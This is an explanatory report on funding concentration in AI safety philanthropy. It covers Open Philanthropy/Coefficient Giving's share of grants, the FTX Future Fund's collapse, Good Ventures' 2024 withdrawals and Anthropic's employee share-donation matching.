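# Whether wealth from AI-company shares will end single-funder dominance of AI safety

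## How one funder came to pay for most AI safety work

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as the misuse of AI to build biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems. Some of this work takes place in AI companies, universities and government institutes, and much of the rest in nonprofits that depend on donations. For about a decade, most of those donations came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. One grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, chose most of the recipients.

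Founders, employees and early investors of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, now hold shares that could pay for as much grantmaking as the main funder does, or more. A foundation also owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Whether this wealth will end the main funder's dominance depends partly on how dominant that funder was to begin with, and estimates of that differ widely.

### What the grants pay for

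AI safety grants mostly pay for people's time and, increasingly, for the computing power needed to run experiments on AI models. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, and Emily Oehlsen is its president. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, they divide the work the organisation supports into three categories: visibility (finding out what AI systems can do), safeguards (techniques and rules that limit the damage) and capacity (the supply of trained people and of organisations to employ them).

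Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples of work on visibility, safeguards and capacity. The visibility examples are Cybench, a Stanford test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and Epoch AI, an institute that publishes data on the growth of AI. The safeguards example is Redwood Research, a small laboratory that designs protocols that are meant to hold even when a model tries to subvert them. The capacity examples are the MATS programme, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact, which has taught online courses to more than 4,500 people.

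Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants vary widely in size. In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a forum post last updated in January 2025, McAleese put the median grant at about $257,000 and the average at $1.67 million, so a few very large grants made up much of the total. Open Philanthropy gave the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre, £563,600 to spend as it saw fit. It also gave RAND, the American policy research institute, $6 million for its president to use at his discretion.

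### Who paid, 2015 to 2025

Moskovitz and Tuna started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures supplied nearly all the money. As late as 2024, other donors accounted for only about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed across all its causes (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*).

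Open Philanthropy turned to AI in 2015, when few philanthropists worked on it. In 2016 its leaders estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would be as consequential as the Industrial Revolution within twenty years. The field was small, but *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) dates its quick growth from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy went on to spend about $336 million on AI safety, about 12% of its total grants.

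Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, was the second large donor for most of these years. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge that tied his giving to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. His pledge for 2024 came to $42 million, the value of 20,000 ether at the year's lowest price, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million of grants. Part of his money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of recommenders divides it among applicants. The fund recommended $34 million for 89 organisations in its 2025 round, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns about $29 million (86%) of that to AI.

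Several smaller funds operated alongside these two. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to individuals and new projects, with a median grant of $25,000. Manifund lets individual "regrantors" hand out money within days, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager started in 2023, pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. The FTX Future Fund was briefly a large donor in 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. There were fewer independent sources of money than funds, because Open Philanthropy also contributed to funds run by others. It supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation set aside for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024.

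Companies and governments began funding safety work later, mostly from 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, announced a $10 million safety fund, and OpenAI announced $10 million of grants to outside researchers. The British government put £100 million into an AI-model taskforce that later became the UK AI Security Institute. The companies' largest contribution was the salaries of their own safety teams, which grant databases do not include.

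### How large the share was

Even the amount Open Philanthropy gave is uncertain, with at least three figures for 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) counted $28 million of technical grants in the public grants database as of October that year. McAleese used grant data for the whole year and a definition broader than technical research, and arrived at $63.6 million. Coefficient Giving's own figure, from its 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, is $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

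Differences in scope explain some of this. The database also generally leaves out grants that other donors made on Open Philanthropy's advice, as Berger acknowledged. Timing may matter too, since the $168 million counts commitments, and one commitment can cover several years of payments. The organisation's own series is the best available measure of the programme's size because it applies one definition throughout. It shows $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and a pace of over $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

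The denominator is harder still. McAleese's total for 2024 is $111.2 million, which makes Open Philanthropy's share 57%. That total includes the National Science Foundation's programme and the companies' grants to outsiders, but leaves out their internal teams. McAleese estimated the cost of those teams separately, by multiplying the number of safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture by an average salary and then by two for overheads, and got $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Adding it brings the share down to 44%. A reader of the post suggested counting the British taskforce at $20 million a year, and with that the share is 39%. McAleese also cites a rough estimate that relevant academic research is worth about as much as everything that donors from effective altruism pay for. (Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the causes where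 a donation does the most good; many AI safety donors belong to it or are close to it.)

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of eleven grantmakers, has the fullest list of funding for 2025. Its amounts for that year total roughly $550 million, of which $400 million, or 72%, is from Coefficient Giving. The $400 million is based on public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds. One of them covers global catastrophic risks in general, so the figure is probably somewhat too high for AI safety alone. Using the organisation's own figure of $351 million, the share would be about 70%. Many of the other entries are guesses, and some money is counted twice, once when a donor gives it to a fund and again when the fund grants it.

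| What the estimate counts | Year | Coefficient Giving | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants that McAleese could trace | 2024 | $63.6M | $111M | 57% |
| The same, plus company safety teams | 2024 | $63.6M | $143M | 44% |
| The same, plus the British taskforce | 2024 | $63.6M | $163M | 39% |
| McAleese's other funders, with Coefficient Giving's own figure for itself | 2024 | $168M | $216M | 78% |
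| Grantmakers in the *AI safety funder bulletin* | 2025 | $400M | about $550M | 72% |
| The same list, expected amounts | 2026 | $1,000M | about $1,800M | 56% |

For a nonprofit seeking money, the relevant rows are those that exclude company payrolls and government institutes, since it can't apply to either for its running costs. Coefficient Giving probably provided between two thirds and four fifths of this narrower pool in 2024 and 2025. Benjamin Todd, who helped allocate the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, estimated more cautiously in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* that more than half of philanthropic funding came from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's grants are forecast to more than double in 2026, but its share is expected to fall to 56% because other funding, chiefly from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the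 OpenAI Foundation, is expected to grow faster.

### Fungibility, crowding out and the effective number of funders

Suppose a research group needs $1 million and its main funder is ready to pay all of it. A new donor then gives the group $300,000. If the main funder now pays only $700,000 and spends the rest elsewhere, the group is no better off, and the new donor has in effect paid for the next project on the main funder's list. Donations are *fungible* to the extent that a gift to one grantee frees another funder's money for other uses. A gift *crowds out* other funding when it causes another funder to give less to the same grantee. Crowding out is complete in this example because the main funder cuts its grant by the full $300,000. It would have been zero if the main funder had still paid $1 million.

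A field has *single-funder dominance* when one grantmaker decides where so large a share of its money goes that a refusal can close an organisation. Because the definition depends on who makes the decisions, a field with fifty donors who all follow one adviser's list would be about as dominated as a field with a single donor.

A simple measure of concentration is the effective number of funders, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of all funders:

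N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

N is 1 if one funder has all the money and 10 if ten funders have a tenth each. In a hypothetical field where four funders hold 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the money, the squared shares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. These add up to 0.42, so N is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. The field is therefore roughly as concentrated as one with two or three funders of equal size. Because squaring gives the largest share most of the weight, a dozen small new funds would hardly change N.

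The formula gives 2.8 for McAleese's 2024 table. If Coefficient Giving's own figure of $168 million replaces the $63.6 million in the table, the result drops to 1.6, so the dispute over that one entry affects the result more than all the small funds combined. The bulletin's amounts give about 1.8 for 2025, and its projected amounts for 2026 give 2.7. All of these results probably overstate independence, because they count a fund that regrants Good Ventures' money as a separate decision-maker.

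### What dependence on one funder does

Todd noted that Good Ventures often provides 80% of a grantee's budget. If it withdrew, the remaining donors would have to give five times as much as before to keep the organisation at its old size, and few can do that at short notice.

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of its grantmaking in any one area. The foundation made the decision itself, without any negative finding about the grantees' work, and said its leaders had too little time to engage with so many subjects. Though small for the foundation, the cuts mattered to the organisations that lost funding. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures…*, a staff member of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, wrote that its projects on invertebrates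 and wild animals had lost secure funding. The staff member also wrote that, on a speculative estimate, the group had lost significant money for research on digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences. Another foundation took over the insect work until 2026, but the rest had no long-term replacement funding.

Some organisations in the categories Good Ventures would not fund raised money elsewhere, but others had serious trouble. Todd guessed that organisations in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. The Center for AI Safety, which was getting nothing from Open Philanthropy, received $1.1 million in that round, and its political arm received $1.6 million. Lightcone, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong,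 faced a major shortfall. The fund gave out over $19 million, above its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, but could not fill all the gaps.

A dominant funder's mistakes also affect more of the field than those of one donor among many. 22tom found that Open Philanthropy's technical grants, excluding those for testing what models can do, had fallen by about 80% since 2022. That count rests on a few hours with an incomplete database and stops in October, so the exact percentage is unreliable. But a decline fits the organisation's later admission that it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and that in 2025 it was trying to catch up. Todd attributed part of the shortfall to difficulty hiring staff for that programme. Because the field lacked several large funders, one employer's recruitment problem held back much of a research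 area instead of limiting just one source of money.

Dependence also gives grantees a reason to keep criticism to themselves. It is hard to know how often this happens, since people who stay silent leave no record. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes one open critic, Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, who accused Coefficient Giving of denying her group money because it served Anthropic's interests. Elmore had no grant to lose, so her openness is consistent with the worry about silence but doesn't prove it, and no published evidence supports her claim about motives. Transformer, a news publication on AI, reported the accusation even though Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, as the article discloses.

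There is also a good case for having one dominant funder. Judging technical research takes expertise, and a large funder can hire more experts. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving has 70 staff working on AI safety, against 13 at Longview and eight at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A large funder can make bets that no small fund could, such as the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It can also move quickly. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and a $10 million grant for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety took twelve days from the first conversation. With ten equal funders, each grantee would have to write ten applications and satisfy ten sets of priorities.

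A single funder can also pay for disagreement. Berger and Oehlsen point to two studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons, both by groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. Open Philanthropy also gave the top prize in an essay contest on AI risk to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. These examples are evidence that it tolerates disagreement about research findings, but a grantee who disputes the funder's strategy or its choice of recipients takes a different kind of risk.

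Grantmaking takes expertise, but skilled grantmakers need not all work in one place. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes philanthropists who have tens of billions of dollars to give but must wait for advice from a tiny number of people. An employer seeking applicants has an interest in describing the shortage that way. But Coefficient Giving does cite its own lack of staff time as the main limit on its growth, and Todd observed that the same limit made it likely to overlook new organisations that needed less than $250,000.

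### The appeal of October 2025

Coefficient Giving had come to much the same view of its position by 2 October 2025, when it published its appeal for more funders. (It took its current name a month later.) It conceded that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". It gave its slowness on technical research as an example of a blind spot, and said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making grants in that area in the meantime.

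The appeal gives two further reasons, both about what Good Ventures' money cannot do. Some opportunities fall outside the foundation's preferences, including certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. The source of a donation also affects what a recipient can achieve in policy work, more than it does in, say, delivering health services. A right-of-centre group benefits from donors its audience recognises as right-of-centre, and a group working on European rules benefits from European donors. Many grantees also want to take only a minority of their budget from any one source. Under that limit, a dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one more dollar, and Open Philanthropy had occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches for the same purpose.

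In its appeal, Coefficient Giving said that outside donors who ask for advice can typically find grants "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' last dollar in AI safety. It published no calculation behind this figure, and it was addressing people whose money it hoped to guide. The matching effect supports the claim only in part, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent the dollar it adds on something else. The gain is the difference in value between the two uses, which may be well below the value of a full extra dollar.

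The last reason is that the field as a whole has too little money. Coefficient Giving compared it with climate philanthropy, which received about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, roughly twenty times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies a total of $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, four to seven times McAleese's figure for the same year. Coefficient Giving's own $168 million would be only 22% to 37% of that total. This is hard to reconcile with the other estimates of its share unless the comparison counts much work that they leave out, and the appeal includes no breakdown that would settle the question.

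Coefficient Giving wanted new donors to give at least $250,000 a year each. In return, it offered to design grant portfolios for them, evaluate opportunities, and put them in touch with independent funds, including Longview's. It was already advising more than twenty individual donors in the field. Their money spreads the cost among more funders and lets grantees show that they do not depend on Good Ventures alone. Transformer pointed out that new donors, including Anthropic employees, can correct blind spots only if they do not leave their decisions to Coefficient Giving.

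## The FTX Future Fund and the return to one funder, 2022 to 2025

For most of 2022, AI safety groups had a second large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire through his stake in FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded. On 28 February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. FTX went bankrupt less than nine months later. The Future Fund is the obvious precedent for philanthropy that depends on shares in one young company, though funding from AI-company shares differs from it in ways that matter to grantees.

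### What the Future Fund paid for

The FTX Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion (*Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). Open Philanthropy was then giving roughly $400 million a year across all its causes, a figure inferred from its 2024 statement that it had nearly doubled its annual giving in two years, to more than $750 million. Most of the Future Fund's money came from Bankman-Fried, and three of his colleagues also contributed. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with a team that included the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the originators of effective altruism.

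The fund's main experiment was regranting, in which selected people outside the staff gave away its money. As the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) explains, each regrantor had a budget, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. Regrantors found projects, dealt with applicants and recommended grants. Fund staff screened each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, then paid the grantee. Staff were less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things. The fund began with 21 regrantors, whose names it kept private, and had more than 100 by April.

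It also held an open call, which gave applicants three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69 of them, about 4%. By its own account the call went somewhat worse than expected, and it had no plans to run another in the following months. Its staff chose a third group of grants themselves. The FTX Future Fund's *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022) gives the totals for roughly the first four months:

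| Who or what selected the grants | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | $5M |
| Fund staff | 25 | $73M | $5M |
| All (rounded separately) | 262 | $132M | $20M |

Only about 15% of the Future Fund's money went to AI, less than to biosecurity or to effective altruism itself, so the fund was less important to AI safety than one would assume from its headline figures. But it did change who could approve a grant. Regrantors chose more than half of its AI spending, although staff chose more than half of its spending overall, and the fund typically decided on regrantors' recommendations within 72 hours.

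These new decision-makers were less independent of Open Philanthropy than one would expect from their number. When a forum reader asked what the fund would add, its team replied that their worldview was very similar to Open Philanthropy's, but that they hoped to find different projects through their open call and regranting.

### What changed while it lasted

The fund wanted to start organisations as well as support existing ones. It looked for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it asked founders of new organisations to send a one-minute video. It also listed "increased compensation" among the ways it might draw professionals, academics and students into its fields. This doesn't show what grantees actually earned. But organisations in a small field recruit from the same people, so if one rich funder is willing to pay more, other funders'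 grantees probably have to raise their salaries to compete.

Open Philanthropy had adjusted to the new money too. Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, later explained that without FTX it would have to consider "a substantially larger set of funding opportunities". In other words, it had been leaving some projects to FTX. Moskovitz had also become less worried about the field's dependence on him. In a forum discussion that Open Philanthropy opened in 2024 about his later cuts, he wrote that he had never thought two funders were enough, but had seen FTX's arrival as "momentum" towards having more.

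### The collapse of November 2022

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In an open letter, they warned that the fund would probably not pay many of the grants it had committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research. He denied it, and a jury convicted him a year later.

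The collapse left some grantees without promised money after they had hired people or left jobs in expectation of it. Others had received their grants but risked losing them through *clawback*, in which a bankruptcy estate (the body that gathers a failed company's assets for its creditors) demands the return of payments the company made before it failed. Gifts are especially exposed because the giver received nothing in exchange that creditors could claim. American law generally allows an estate to pursue gifts made in the two years before a bankruptcy if the giver was insolvent or intended to defraud its creditors. Every Future Fund grant was made within that period.

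The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report that found some researchers at leading universities had not received promised funds, while others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. Transformer later wrote that the Future Fund's grants were clawed back.

Open Philanthropy invited applications that month from FTX grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. They could apply if FTX had not paid them, or if it had but they wanted to set the money aside for creditors and depositors. Open Philanthropy did not guarantee funding, and would judge applications by its usual standard, with some allowance for the value of continuity.

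One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy could insure grantees against clawback instead, which might cost little and would spare them a long worry. A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy didn't expect to offer this. Another reader pointed out that an estate has more reason to sue a small charity if a rich foundation has promised to pay. The same reader distinguished legal clawback from "moral clawback", where a grantee feels obliged to return stolen money even though no court requires it. Moral clawback would be hard to insure, because the grantee would partly decide whether the loss had occurred.

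Other large donors could help in two ways. They could add money to Open Philanthropy's own rescue, which its staff described as "effectively funging us", meaning that the gift would mostly save Open Philanthropy money. The other option, and the only one that gave grantees another decision-maker, was to ask Open Philanthropy to forward applications, with the applicants' permission, and then make their own grant decisions.

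The full cost of the rescue is hard to establish because Open Philanthropy listed its grants to affected organisations separately from the $753,162 it recorded for helping individual Future Fund grantees change careers.

### A higher bar for everyone

FTX's collapse also hurt groups that had never taken its money. Open Philanthropy had no investments in FTX, but in November 2022 it paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" programmes, which aimed to protect humanity's long-run future and included AI safety. It still honoured existing commitments and made some urgent grants. Karnofsky wrote that it would have to fund a smaller proportion of applicants because more were competing for its money. He also cited the growth of the field and the fall in Meta's share price, which had reduced the capital available.

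The pause lasted about a month and a half. In Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, published in January 2023, Karnofsky described how the organisation had set its new standard. Staff ranked nearly all their longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-linked funders had made. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes split a grant into parts for the ranking, since the first $1 million given to a project may do far more good than the next.

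They then estimated how much they could afford to spend each year. If capital earns a real return r and the funder wants to spend it all in n years, the constant yearly spending, as a share of the initial capital, is

r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

At a 5% return, this comes to about 8% a year over 20 years and 5.5% over 50 years, so the choice of horizon made less difference than one might expect. Staff divided the ranked grants into tiers, compared the cost of funding each tier with these budgets, and chose a cut-off with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition". They left room for spending to roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate.

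About 40% of the previous 18 months' longtermist grantmaking, measured in dollars, would have clearly passed the new bar. Another 30% would have passed only under certain conditions, such as taking little staff time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would pass was 55%. Open Philanthropy still expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, as better applications replaced weaker ones. But because of the fraud at FTX, grantees near the old bar now faced a higher standard at Open Philanthropy.

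Open Philanthropy also tried to attract other donors. In late 2023 it offered $2 for every $1 that others gave to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. A later update to *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA* (Linch, calebp and Barnes, 2023) reported that donors had taken up about $1.5 million of the $3.5 million on offer. Even if donors had taken up the full offer, Open Philanthropy would have provided two thirds of the combined money.

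### Good Ventures' withdrawals of 2024

Open Philanthropy grew quickly after the collapse, and by early 2024 it had added five programme areas in two years. When Good Ventures announced in June 2024 that it would withdraw from some areas, it said this expansion had left its leaders short of time. The announcement did not name the areas it was leaving, but Forum users listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing and "digital minds" (AI systems that might be sentient). Berger confirmed that Good Ventures would not fund research on the moral status of digital minds, which his staff had wanted to explore.

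In the discussion under Open Philanthropy's post, Moskovitz wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all "more finite than capital". He said he had long deferred to his advisers, and each new area had brought controversies that he then had to defend. He was open to persuasion on insect welfare but not yet persuaded, and he preferred that someone with stronger convictions take it over. He worried that work on digital minds would lead the public to associate AI safety with films about conscious killer robots.

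One reader proposed that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker, so that its choices would no longer reflect on Moskovitz. He replied that he had once suggested this himself, and that his team had correctly told him critics would blame him anyway. As an example, he said many San Francisco residents resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because a group that Good Ventures had funded in 2019 for unrelated work later backed Boudin. If donors are right to expect such blame, a dominant funder can't easily end its dominance by handing its money to others.

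Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, was the most persistent critic. He argued that Open Philanthropy staff could no longer fund what they considered most cost-effective, and called this a huge shift. Berger agreed that the new limits were more than trivial but called "huge" a judgement. By share of spending, Berger had the better case, since the cuts were small. But Habryka's concern was that researchers might avoid unusual questions in general if they could not predict which ones would lose them their funding. Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's account of what people in the field felt, that his decisions had had "a chilling effect", and said he had not intended it.

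Habryka also accused Open Philanthropy of helping to create the dependence it now regretted. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to make it easier for new donors to give. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to support this work and discouraged him from doing it, though he conceded that it could reasonably have expected Tallinn, the main donor behind both, to pay. Moskovitz said he was sorry if that had happened and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. Berger called the reliance on one funder "a structural risk".

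Critics and defenders disagreed about whether politics had played a part. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy avoided American groups with right-wing associations. Another participant countered that it had funded immigration work at the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and a criminal-justice programme at the American Conservative Union. Those grants are weak evidence about its AI funding because they were for other causes.

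Stronger evidence came on 1 October 2025, when Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy and reopen funding for research on digital minds. Berger did not think the change was huge, because Open Philanthropy could by then take such projects to more donors. But one couple had decided both to cut off the main source of money for research on digital minds and, almost sixteen months later, to restore it.

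### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

Anthropic's founders and staff also owe their wealth to one young company, and many of them share FTX's links to effective altruism. But Anthropic has a real product and revenue, as Transformer noted in March 2026. In the same article, Jeff Kaufman, who directs the detection programme at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued that nobody would claw back gifts of lawfully earned Anthropic shares, even if the AI industry collapsed.

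He is right about gifts already made. An employee personally owns the shares she has earned. If she gives them to a charity and the company later fails, creditors can claim what the company still owns, which doesn't include those shares. A later fall in the share price doesn't make the gift unlawful either, and a charity that has sold the shares keeps the cash.

This protection has limits. A donor who was personally insolvent at the time of the gift could expose the charity to her own creditors, and proof of fraud at the company could raise questions about how she got her wealth. A gift from the company itself is also different, because the failed company would then be the donor.

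None of this helps a charity that has only a promise. The donor still owns the shares, so the charity bears the risk that their price will fall or that she will change her mind. Suppose a founder with $5 billion in shares pledges 80%, or $4 billion. If the price falls by 90% before she gives, she can keep her pledge by giving $400 million. If she gives nothing, the charity usually has no remedy, because public giving pledges of this kind are not legally binding. An organisation that has already hired staff expecting her money is then in much the same position as a Future Fund grantee with an unpaid commitment, even though there was no fraud.

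Nor does lawful wealth protect grantees from a higher bar. Moskovitz's fortune was lawful, and no bankruptcy estate was seeking the return of his grants, yet the fall in Meta's shares was one of the reasons Open Philanthropy became more selective in 2022. (Karnofsky did caution that Meta made up less of the couple's portfolio than some people assumed.)

Anthropic's potential donors far outnumber the four people who paid for the Future Fund, so one person's disgrace or change of heart would not end all their giving. But they hold shares in the same company, and a fall in its share price would reduce the value of everything they have promised but not yet given at the same time. The effective number of funders does not measure this risk, because it does not account for whether the funders' money comes from the same source.

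## How Anthropic's founders and staff promised shares to charity, 2021 to 2025

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they left to build a company around safety from the start. Anthropic paid its staff partly in shares, as most start-ups do, but it also made the less usual promise to add shares of its own to those that employees gave to charity. About half of its employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of what they own. Employees pick the causes themselves, so none of their money is reserved for AI safety.

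### Ties to effective altruism

Some of the founders were interested in charity long before they were wealthy. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, once shared a car to an event for doctoral students on an academic fellowship. Kaplan recalls in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that they discussed how to find the charities that do the most good. In 2010 Amodei, still a student, became the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their earnings to effective charities. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) counts at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among the group's roughly 12,000 members. They include the co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark.

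Anthropic also has family and social ties to effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister. Transformer calls Ben Mann an Anthropic co-founder, though he is not one of the seven listed in the company's prospectus. In 2019 he published a blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's main AI laboratory.

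Anthropic's first investors were people close to effective altruism. One of its later investors said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* that more than 20 venture capital firms had turned the company down. No conventional venture firm led a funding round until 2023.

Transformer reports that the Amodeis have since distanced themselves from effective altruism. In early 2025 one effective altruist objected to the common description of Anthropic as "founded by EAs", writing that the founders never mentioned the movement in interviews and denied belonging to it when journalists asked.

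The founders' history and their denials are compatible, because someone can keep a promise to give away a tenth of her income without accepting the movement's name or its opinions about which causes matter most. The founders' distancing from the movement gives AI safety groups more reason to be unsure where the money will go than to doubt that the founders will give.

Membership of the movement alone can't explain the scale of the promises either. Anthropic already had more than 800 employees in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, so the known Giving What We Can members are a small minority. Many of the others who pledged shares probably did so because the company's offer was generous.

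### The matching programme

In its 2022 job advertisements, Anthropic promised to match employees' donations of shares to charity three to one, on up to half of each employee's equity grant. By early 2025, its careers page listed a one-to-one match for new recruits, on up to a quarter of the grant. The exact date of the change is uncertain, but it was most likely around the start of 2025. The old terms seem to have still been on offer in February 2023.

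An employee who had helped colleagues plan their donations confirmed in 2025 that earlier staff kept the better terms. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, also describes a three-to-one match for longer-serving employees and a one-to-one match for newer ones. It is less clear which match applies to people who joined under the old terms but had not pledged anything when those terms ended. By one account, the three-to-one match is safe only for those who had both joined and pledged by then.

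Suppose an employee gives $1 million of shares. Under the early terms Anthropic adds $3 million and charities get $4 million, while under the later terms it adds $1 million and they get $2 million. The limits on how much an employee can give widen the gap:

| | Early terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | $1M | $1M |
| Anthropic adds | $3M | $1M |
| Charities receive | $4M | $2M |
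| Smallest equity grant that allows this gift | $2M | $4M |
| Most that charities can receive from a $4M grant | $8M | $2M |

The last row compares two employees who each hold $4 million of equity and give as much as the match covers. The early employee gives $2 million and Anthropic adds $6 million, so charities receive twice the value of her equity. The later employee gives $1 million and Anthropic adds $1 million, so charities receive half the value of hers. Anthropic therefore cut the maximum charities can receive from new staff and the match by three quarters, by lowering the match from 3-to-1 to 1-to-1 and halving the portion of equity it covers.

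Anthropic matches shares rather than dollars, so a change in the share price doesn't affect the match ratio. If the price doubles between the pledge and the transfer, the $4 million becomes $8 million. If the price falls, the employee's part and the company's part lose the same percentage of their value.

A rough calculation from early 2025 gives an idea of how much the matching ratio mattered to charities. It assumed that Anthropic was worth $60 billion, that founders and staff owned 30% of it, that half of their shares had vested (become theirs to keep), and that a fifth of the holders would give away a fifth of their vested shares over four years. Charities would then receive $90 million a year without a match, $180 million with a one-to-one match and $360 million with a three-to-one match. The assumed giving now looks low, since about half of employees joined the programme and investors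 valued Anthropic at $183 billion by September 2025, though one reader at the time thought it very optimistic.

The match covers only gifts to registered charities, so in the United States it excludes political campaigns. One employee who had pledged half of their equity later wondered whether that was a mistake, because political donations might do more good than the match and the tax savings combined. Some money that AI safety advocates might want to spend on elections is therefore committed to charity.

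### From shares to grants

Some donated shares go first into a *donor-advised fund*, a charitable account run by a registered charity called the sponsor. The sponsor becomes the legal owner of the shares, and the donor can't take them back, but she can later recommend grants from the account.

She gets her tax deduction for the year of the transfer, even if no working charity receives anything for another decade. Under the federal rules in force until the end of 2025, a donor who had held her shares for more than a year could generally deduct their full market value, and neither she nor the sponsor owed capital gains tax on the shares' increase in value. A private foundation was less attractive for an employee of an unlisted company, because a donor who gave unlisted shares to one could generally deduct only what she had paid for them.

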